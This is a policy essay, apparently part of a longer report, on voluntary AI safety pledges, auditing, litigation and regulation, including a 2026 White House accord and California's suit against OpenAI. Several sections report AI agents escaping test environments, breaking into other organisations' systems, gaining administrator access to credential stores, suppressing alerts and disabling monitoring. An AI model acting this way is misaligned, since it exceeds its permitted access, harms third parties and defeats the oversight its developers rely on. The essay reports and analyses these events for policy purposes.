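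Websites paid TRUSTe, the privacy certifier that had vouched for companies missing from the Safe Harbor list, for a seal that told visitors their data would be handled responsibly. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were, on average, less trustworthy than sites without it. A dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a well-known one, and a certifier that lives on fees has little reason to turn it away if nobody checks the certifier's work. The finding therefore doesn't mean that the seal made sites less trustworthy.

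In 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with skipping yearly reviews that it had told the public it carried out. Visitors to a certified website could not have noticed this. Back-checks like those in Gujarat could have caught it much earlier.

### What government testers can see

Government testers need a developer's cooperation, though not its fees. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies and several governments agreed that governments should take part in testing the most capable models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary and did not specify how long testers would have or what they could examine. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not let the UK's testing institute examine models before release. Even in 2025, Google gave the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public had it.

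An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages AI developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a model before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

The detailed terms are harder to establish because the White House kept them private. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies went to a meeting about them in early August. In a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, the AI governance writer Goryachev (2026) describes a window of "up to 30 days" with confidentiality protections. If that wording is right, 30 days is the maximum, and a company that hands over its model two days before launch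 has still taken part.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. Keeping test results secret is often sensible, since a description of how to get dangerous help from a model is itself dangerous, but secrecy about the rules is much harder to defend. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word if they don't know what it agreed to submit, or when.

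Government testers have an advantage that private auditors will struggle to match. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists government capabilities that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. It adds that frontier developers already work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. Those partnerships are voluntary, so a developer may give a tester who causes trouble less access to its next model. The tester therefore faces a milder form of the pressure on an auditor who fears losing a client.

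### What companies do with the findings

Testing can't improve a company's conduct if the company ignores the results. In the Belfer Center paper *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies responded to test results. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and specialist organisations, dated between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed the findings in stages.

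| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met set criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies had visibly responded to 25 of the 179 serious findings, or 14%. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company said publicly that the finding had prompted it.

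This test is demanding because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or credited its own staff with the fix, counts as having done nothing. The 86% is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies ignore testers, for the same reason that a zero from a tracker is poor evidence of a broken promise. The study also relies on published reports. If a government institute warns a developer privately and the developer fixes the problem before release, the warning and the fix may not appear in the data, and those may be the cases in which testing works best.

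Even so, companies have good reason to publicize a repair, since it makes them look responsible, yet they did so for only one serious finding in seven. Governments did little more. The Belfer Center study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. It recommends borrowing from the oversight of food, drugs, transport and finance, which has formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the fault and checking the repair.

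### The accord of 29 September 2026

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" tries to build some of these procedures inside the companies. It also goes by the name White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

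1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls work.
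4. **An independent committee of the board.** It receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

Recent incidents prompted the line about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar ones. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

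The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and states no penalty. Duball reports that Trump mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but he was talking about catching people who misuse AI, not companies that break the accord.

The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

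### Five dates

In September the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. (The White House now names Musk's company as SpaceX.)

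| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent committee of its board, which will check whether the company is following the accord | End of January 2027 |

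As of 6 December 2026, none of the five dates has passed, so it is too early to tell whether they will be met. The dates are still an improvement on the original text, because outsiders will be able to spot a missed one, as they did after Seoul.

The last item is worded more softly than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that companies "will aim to have" the committee meet. A company whose committee first met in March could say it had aimed for January.

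The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, when an audit will hardly have begun, so in most companies the committee will probably have only management's account to rely on. A company could meet all five deadlines before an auditor had examined any of its models.

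### Five weaknesses in the auditor clause

| Question | What the companies have agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Each company hires its own | Which firms qualify, and which conflicts of interest rule them out |
| Who pays? | No separate arrangement, so presumably the company | Whether the auditor can afford to displease its client |
| What can the auditor see? | Enough, in theory, to assess whether the controls work | Access to models, staff and records |
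| Who reads the report? | The board committee | Whether the government or the public sees any of it |
| When must the audit finish? | No date | Everything |

Criticism of the first two terms has come partly from auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence or say who is qualified to do the work, so two developers could satisfy the same clause with audits of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls. Another might agree on a scope that excludes the biggest risks, and then show customers a favourable report.

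Desai would gain from rules that send work to accredited firms like Schellman, but the argument doesn't depend on that. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor similarly warns that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. This is the Gujarat problem from the auditor's side. When clients choose their auditors, lenient firms win business, and even honest firms have to compete with them.

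Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent review of their work. Disclosure is a much weaker remedy than the one in Gujarat, because a board that knows its auditor has a conflict of interest can hire it anyway. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult for AI, since few firms can do the job. Desai notes that people who understand how models behave often don't know how to examine a company's controls. But the six signatories could pay into one fund and let someone else match auditors to companies. They could also pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests, which should be easier with a model than with a smokestack because the model can be kept unchanged.

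The accord goes further on access than Responsible Care, whose auditors certified only a management system. An AI auditor is supposed to report whether the controls work, but that will be judged against minimum standards that each company sets for itself. If a company sets an easy standard in January, an honest auditor may have to report that it passed.

The missing completion date matters more for AI than it would for a factory, because a company may have released a new model by the time the auditor has finished with the old one. Repeated testing is possible. According to Desai, the American accountants' body AICPA and a company called AIUC now offer an ordinary audit of security controls together with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The accord's signatories haven't committed to any such schedule.

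### How much a private report can do

In the model from the first section, an audit raises p, the chance that someone notices a breach. But customers, staff or legislators can react only if the auditor finds the breach and reports it honestly, and the findings reach them.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an auditor finds a breach 80% of the time and reports it candidly half the time, and that one in five reports to the board becomes public. The chance that the audit exposes the breach is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. If outsiders already had a separate 0.3 chance of noticing, the total chance of exposure, p, rises to 1 − (0.7 × 0.92), or about 0.36. In the original example, keeping the promise cost the company 20 and an exposed breach cost it 50, so p has to reach 0.4 before keeping the promise pays, slightly more than it reaches with the private audit.

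| | Chance that the audit exposes the breach | p overall | Expected cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 0.30 | 15.0 |
| Private audit, half of auditors candid | 0.08 | 0.36 | 17.8 |
| Private audit, all auditors candid | 0.16 | 0.41 | 20.6 |
| Published audit, half of auditors candid | 0.40 | 0.58 | 29.0 |

With these numbers, publication has a greater effect than the auditor's candour. A company that knows the report will be public has more reason to pressure the auditor, so candour might fall once publication is compulsory. But it would have to fall a long way, to about 18%, before the company did better by breaking its promise.

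The calculation leaves out what the board might do without outside pressure. Directors who read that a safeguard has failed may order a repair, and the accord tells them to. That is the best argument for the fourth layer, though it would be stronger if the accord said what a committee should do when the repair means delaying a profitable model.

Companies can reasonably object to publishing a full audit, because it would show attackers where the weak points are. They could still publish the auditor's name, what the auditor examined and left out, and its overall conclusion. None of the five December milestones requires companies to publish even the auditor's name.

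### The case for letting companies set the rules

Supporters of the accord see its looseness as a strength. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI and in many ways a positive step, though he adds that it leaves questions unanswered. Huang said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned", which implies that companies will police themselves because they would otherwise lose customers.

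The most persuasive evidence on this side is that the accord went from no deadlines to five in about nine weeks, while Congress was at an impasse. If the first audits go badly, the companies can change the method at their next meeting without waiting for a legislature. Nobody has much experience auditing frontier models, so a law that set the procedure now could easily set the wrong one.

The accord also shares some of the features that made the PFOA phase-out work. It has only six signatories, and all of them accepted the same duties and dates. But the PFOA manufacturers reported to EPA, while the AI companies report to their own boards. The task force can ask about their progress, as it did in December, but the implied threat of legislation is weak while the president opposes it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in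 the race between developers would reduce the risks, according to Duball.

The argument from flexibility is sound for testing methods, which do need to change. But it isn't a reason for each company to pick its own auditor, or for the auditor's conclusions to stay private. Other industries have already dealt with these questions, and faster AI progress doesn't make the answers obsolete.

### A standards body for the industry

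A shared testing body could stop individual companies from choosing their own auditors. In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

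If members paid into a common budget and the body assigned the testers, the arrangement would be quite like Gujarat's. But the body would have only a few large members, each supplying a big share of the money, so any of them could put pressure on it by threatening to leave. The members would presumably also help write the standards.

Amodei wants companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, and OpenAI has backed a House bill that would require evaluators inside the labs. Evaluators who work inside a company will see far more than visiting auditors, but they may also come to think like the staff they are checking. Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. A rival has no reason to hide a fault, but it might exaggerate one, or go easy on a company that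 will soon be testing its own model. Few developers will want to show a competitor an unreleased product.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She would also want agreed ways of measuring, channels for telling outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix the problems testers find. The accord contains that duty but leaves the company's own staff and directors to enforce it.

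American law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine members or expel them from the business, under the supervision of a federal regulator. The nuclear industry's institute could also rely on government power, because it could send a bad assessment to the authority that licensed the plant. But an AI company that failed a voluntary body's tests could leave the body and release the model anyway.

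## When can a company be sued over a safety promise?

Courts will rarely enforce a pledge just because a company made it to a government. They are more willing to act when a company has told the public something untrue, and pledges often lead companies to make public statements about safety. A company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes, but leaving doesn't erase what it has already told customers and investors. The rules differ between countries and between American states. What follows is mostly American law because most of the leading AI companies are American.

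### Contract and estoppel

To win a contract claim, a claimant must show that the two sides agreed on reasonably definite terms, intended to be legally bound, and exchanged something of value. A pledge to a government usually fails the last two tests. The company promises to test its models, and the government promises nothing in return. The text also tends to describe the pledge as voluntary, and Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", which hardly suggests that anyone meant it to be legally binding.

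Companies often sign pledges so that the government will hold off legislating. A lawyer could argue that this makes a pledge a contract, because the government gives something in return, but the argument is weak because the officials who collect pledges generally can't promise what a legislature will do. Even if the pledge were a contract, members of the public couldn't enforce it unless the parties had meant to give them that right.

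Someone who paid for a promise is in a better position to sue. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, claimed that it had deceived him by taking his money and then going back on its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected the suit in 2026 because he had waited too long to file it, according to ArcaMax, so the verdict does little to show whether a claim filed on time would have succeeded.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise even if the promisor received nothing in return, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The claimant must show that the company made a definite promise, that the company should have expected someone to rely on it, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Suppose an AI company assures a hospital in writing that it will keep a model's safeguards unchanged for two years, and the hospital spends $1 million building a system around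 the model. If the company removes the safeguards after six months, the hospital has a decent claim.

A government that dropped a bill after receiving a pledge has also relied on that pledge, but no court could easily calculate damages for the missing law. The Seoul pledge lets companies' approaches "evolve", so it is hard to argue that anyone could reasonably rely on a particular version. In England, promissory estoppel generally works only as a defence, so the British government couldn't use it to sue a signatory.

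### Promises as evidence of proper care

The Canadian chemical makers' lawyers feared that a court would use a voluntary text as a standard of care, and Florida's case against OpenAI shows that they had reason to. In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused harm. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that OpenAI took on its duties voluntarily. It also alleges that OpenAI hurried the testing of GPT-4o, and compares that conduct with the company's own safety framework.

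A published framework doesn't become binding in this way. But a court can treat it as evidence of what a careful developer would do, and the company will find it awkward to argue that its own precautions were unnecessary. A negligence claim also requires an injury, so it can't succeed against a company that skipped its tests but caused no harm.

### Why "we aim to" is hard to litigate

Deception law doesn't require an injury of that kind, and states use tests similar to the FTC's. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is "fraudulent" under this law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone believed it or lost money.

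What a claimant has to prove depends on whether the company's statement was about the future or the present. Suppose a company says it will test every model. Failing to do so later doesn't by itself make that a lie, so the claimant usually has to show that the company never meant to do it. If the company instead says that it does test every model, one untested model makes the statement false.

| Statement | What a claimant would need to prove |
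|---|---|
| "We aim to monitor our training runs" | The company wasn't really trying |
| "We have robust monitoring" | The monitoring was too weak to deserve the word, which experts will dispute |
| "We will monitor every run" | The company didn't intend to when it said so |
| "We monitor every run" | At least one run went unmonitored |

Almost any spending on monitoring is evidence that a company was trying, so the first statement is nearly impossible to prove false. A single page of the company's own records can disprove the last, although a court might decide that one missed run out of thousands was too trivial to matter.

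Even a promise with a specific number can be hard to sue over. Florida alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI, and gave it only 1–2%. But in its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI committed 20% of only the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team after less than a year, so it could argue that the full amount never came due.

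Florida describes this episode in its account of the facts but does not include it in the list of misleading statements under its main deception count. That list focuses on claims about ChatGPT itself, including that it is safe and adequately tested. One likely reason is that Florida must show that a statement would mislead consumers to their detriment, and few people choose a chatbot based on how many chips the company's researchers have.

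### When investors can sue

Investors may care more about such things, and a fall in the share price gives them a measurable loss. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, an investor must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement of fact, that the fact was material (important to a reasonable investor), and that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money because of it. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance, on the theory that the market price reflects the company's public statements.

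Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have long had public shareholders, but they sell so many other things that a broken safety promise might barely move their shares. The threat is greater for a company that depends on AI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was expected to file for a share listing within weeks, and ArcaMax reported similar expectations for Musk's SpaceX.

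A company faces stricter liability when it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The company also can't use the statutory protection that covers many forecasts by companies that are already public. A claim about safety testing is therefore legally riskier in that document than in a blog post.

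Warnings can also mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for reporting no material change in its risks after Google had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company that tells investors its agents "could" escape from a test, when several already have, would risk a similar claim.

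### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a similar issue. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

The case centres on an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models and were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

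The claim about promises appears early in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold the models. The state calls these assurances misleading for three reasons:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed, during testing and training, safeguards that it puts in its released models.
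- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped.
- It broke its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its defences were too weak.

Most of these alleged assurances describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, which makes them easier to litigate than statements of a goal. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, a gap of several days would be strong evidence against it. But the opening of the complaint mostly paraphrases the company, and a lot will depend on what OpenAI actually said. OpenAI could also argue that some of its statements were about released products, not experiments.

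The state presents the Hugging Face attack as one of many. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents in the complaint at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. In another case, they gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents got into their systems, and the state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

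According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The gap would amount to deception only if OpenAI had led people to think the public list was complete. The two totals may also cover different things. California Attorney General Bonta had subpoenaed documents from OpenAI at the end of September, as his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

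### What the state must prove, and what it could win

California's second claim, public nuisance, doesn't require a promise. The state has to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state cites the danger that escaped agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals and banks. If California won on nuisance alone, OpenAI might have to change how it tests models, but the case would add nothing to the law on safety promises.

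The state wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

As with Google's privacy penalty, the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled people instead, the penalty would be $5 billion. The orders may matter more than the penalty, because they could give a court continuing control over how OpenAI runs its experiments.

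OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says that since July it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

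Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI has a point about fairness. But this is a weak defence against the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI said about its own safeguards. The repairs could still help OpenAI if the court has to decide what orders are necessary.

### Does the California case rely on a pledge?

The opening paragraphs of the complaint, which set out the state's theory, don't mention a pledge to a government or SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets it sue over a breach of another law. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that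 it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI's pledges would have been an awkward basis for this suit anyway. The 2023 White House commitments include no promise to contain a model during testing. The Seoul pledge covers development, but it measures risk against thresholds that each company sets for itself. The September 2026 accord fits best, since it requires controls against models hacking other systems, but OpenAI signed it two months after the attack.

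Most other government suits against OpenAI are also about its products and public statements. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

### Private lawsuits

Private claimants have a harder time under the Unfair Competition Law because, since 2004, they have had to show that they lost money or property. This requirement could be a problem for the consumer and online safety groups that sued five AI companies on 12 November 2026 to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit cites company leaders' warnings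 about the dangers of AI. The groups are relying on the companies' admissions, which is almost the reverse of suing over a broken promise. They are also asking for far more than courts normally order in a consumer case.

A class action over the Hugging Face breach would involve a more conventional injury, because Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. But the people affected would need to show that they suffered similar harm. Many of them were probably never OpenAI customers and never read its assurances, so a negligence claim would suit them better than a deception claim.

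### The FTC's position on AI agents

Federal regulators have moved in the same direction as California. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September 2026 that existing law already makes companies responsible for what their AI agents do. He compared an agent to a tool and said no one would ask "what do we do about the tool?" According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the FTC has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

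The FTC's emphasis has changed markedly under Ferguson's leadership. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and in 2025 the agency he now led cancelled it. Consent orders can run for 20 years, but a later commission may cancel them much sooner.

Hacking law is a poor substitute for deception law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the main federal hacking statute requires someone to access a computer intentionally, which is hard to show when nobody told the agents to break in. The FTC's test for deception doesn't require intent.

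Zweifel-Keegan also argues that the FTC can enforce the September accord. He is probably right about the parts that companies describe in public. If a company announced that an outside auditor had examined its controls, and no auditor had, that would be an ordinary false statement. The FTC would have more trouble enforcing a promise of "robust internal controls" or acting on a bad audit that only the board has seen. The president, who sponsored the accord, can also now dismiss FTC commissioners, which could make the agency more or less willing to act.

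### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

A company that says nothing about its monitoring can't mislead anyone about it, so lawsuits over safety promises may push companies towards silence or vaguer wording. In the model from the first section, keeping the promise cost the company 20, and breaking it cost 15 on average. Suppose precise wording exposes the company to lawsuits and raises its direct loss, L, from 10 to 40. The expected cost of a breach becomes 0.3 × (40 + 40) = 24, so the company keeps its promise and pays 20, rather than the 15 it would expect to lose by breaking a vaguer one.

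However, the company can usually choose its words. If it writes "we aim to", L stays at 10 and breaking the promise has an expected cost of 15. The company will therefore prefer the vague wording unless precise wording is worth at least 5 in extra customers or goodwill.

Nike's experience suggests that the effect is real but may not last. In letters and press releases, the company had defended conditions in its overseas factories. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued it under the Unfair Competition Law, claiming the statements were false. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Nike then held back its next public report on corporate responsibility, citing the ruling. It settled for $1.5 million in 2003 and returned to public reporting in 2005, this time with a list of its factories. Kasky didn't have to show any loss of his own, but a private claimant now would.

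Liability could also discourage companies from being open about failures. Boone notes that California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own report that agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and on its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer might well conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But the state also faults OpenAI for what it held back, so withholding information carried legal risk too.

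The objection is weaker when the company doesn't control the wording. A government can write one precise text for every signatory, as EPA did with the PFOA manufacturers, though some companies may then refuse to sign. Large customers can insist on a specific assurance in their contracts. A company selling shares has to disclose material risks even if it dislikes the wording.

Some of the promises that companies would stop making are also worth little. Customers shouldn't put much trust in a developer's promise to monitor its models if the developer will make it only when nobody can enforce it. Companies can also still set ambitious targets under deception law. A company that misses a target and promptly says so faces much less legal risk than one that keeps telling the public it succeeded.

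## When do pledges become law, and when do they delay it?

A company that fears a lawsuit can soften the wording of its promise, which it can't do with a statute. Some pledges have become statutes fairly quickly, such as the German platforms' promise to remove illegal posts within 24 hours. Others have taken the place of a law for years. European carmakers' promise to cut carbon dioxide did that first and later became law.

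### The carmakers' 140 grams

In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. The average in 1995 was 185 g, according to Just Auto's *Cars won’t make ’08 CO2 goal*. Japanese and Korean makers promised to reach the same level by 2009. DieselNet's *EU* describes how ACEA and the Commission monitored progress together, with interim targets and a published annual report.

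By 2003 emissions had fallen 11.8% from their 1995 level (IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts*, 2005). That put them at about 163 g, slightly better than the interim target of 165–170 g. But the makers had been cutting by only about 1.6% a year, and they needed to cut by 3% a year to reach 140 g by 2008. The interim target was so easy that they could meet it while cutting too slowly to reach the final one. A Commission source told Just Auto that the industry would miss by five to eight grams, and that it was "politically incorrect to say it". New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 g, so the industry missed by about 14 g.

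In February 2007 the Commission reviewed its strategy and found that the makers had made progress towards 140 g, but that the EU would miss its own goal of 120 g by 2012 without further measures. As a result, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a compulsory average of 130 g, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each maker got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for every gram above it. At first the charge per car was €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A maker that sold a million cars at five grams over its target would have owed €235 million.

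### Why this promise was easy to turn into law

The promise contained a number and a date, so nobody could seriously dispute that the industry had broken it. The data were also official by the end, because member states replaced the carmakers as the source of the figures in 2003, according to IEMA's *Carmakers fail to deliver on CO2 cuts* (2006). The Commission had said from the start that it would propose a law if the promise failed. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by Transport & Environment, which campaigned for binding limits, says recognition that the promise had failed inspired the law.

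Legislators therefore already had a way of measuring emissions, a system for collecting the figures and a decade of results, and the Regulation explicitly followed the voluntary commitments on what to count. It also kept their weaknesses. The official laboratory test understated the cars' emissions, and for years afterwards emissions on the road fell much less than the test results did.

The drawback was delay, since the Regulation came eleven years after the promise and didn't apply in full for another six. Transport & Environment reports that in 2008 carmakers brought out ranges of fuel-saving cars partly because a law was coming, though record oil prices and new car taxes also encouraged them to. An earlier law might have produced those cars sooner, but it might also have failed to pass, or have set a poor target because nobody yet had good data.

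### Do pledges weaken support for regulation?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether companies can use a modest voluntary effort to head off a stricter law. In experiments, they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on much tougher regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

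That condition creates a trade-off for anyone designing a pledge, because getting every company to sign is the obvious way to limit free-riding but also makes the pledge most likely to reduce demand for a law. At the signing of the September 2026 accord, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that developers were "moving together as one" (Duball). If the result carries over to AI, that impression of unity could have more political effect than anything in the accord's text.

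This finding may not carry over to AI laws, because the experiments recorded what people said about environmental rules, not how a legislature voted. Years of AI pledges also don't seem to have reassured the American public. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos survey published a week before the accord, three-quarters of respondents thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent major harm.

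A pledge that weakens support for a law can still benefit the public. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, built a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator. In the model, when the regulator is active, a company regulates itself to forestall a public rule. This saves the government the cost of administering one but also causes delay. Whether the public gains depends on how much harm the company does in the meantime, which is hard to estimate for AI because the worst harms people fear haven't happened.

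### Three laws on the most capable AI models

California, New York and the EU have each put part of the AI companies' promises into law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same as California | General-purpose models, with extra safety duties normally above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Companies with the main duties | Those with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | No revenue threshold |
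| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no false statements about it | The same, plus registration with a new state office | Assess and reduce severe risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Varies with the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
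| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcement by December 2026 | No known penalty | Not yet in force | No known fine |
| Taken from pledges | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The same | Safety frameworks, with more say over their contents |

The American figures come mainly from law firm summaries, including McGuireWoods (2025) on California and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

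### What California made compulsory

SB 53 turns the central promise of the Seoul summit into a legal duty. A large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't publish a framework or ignores the one it has published. But the law leaves the contents to the company. Staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul pledge has a similar clause, which says that companies' approaches "may evolve".

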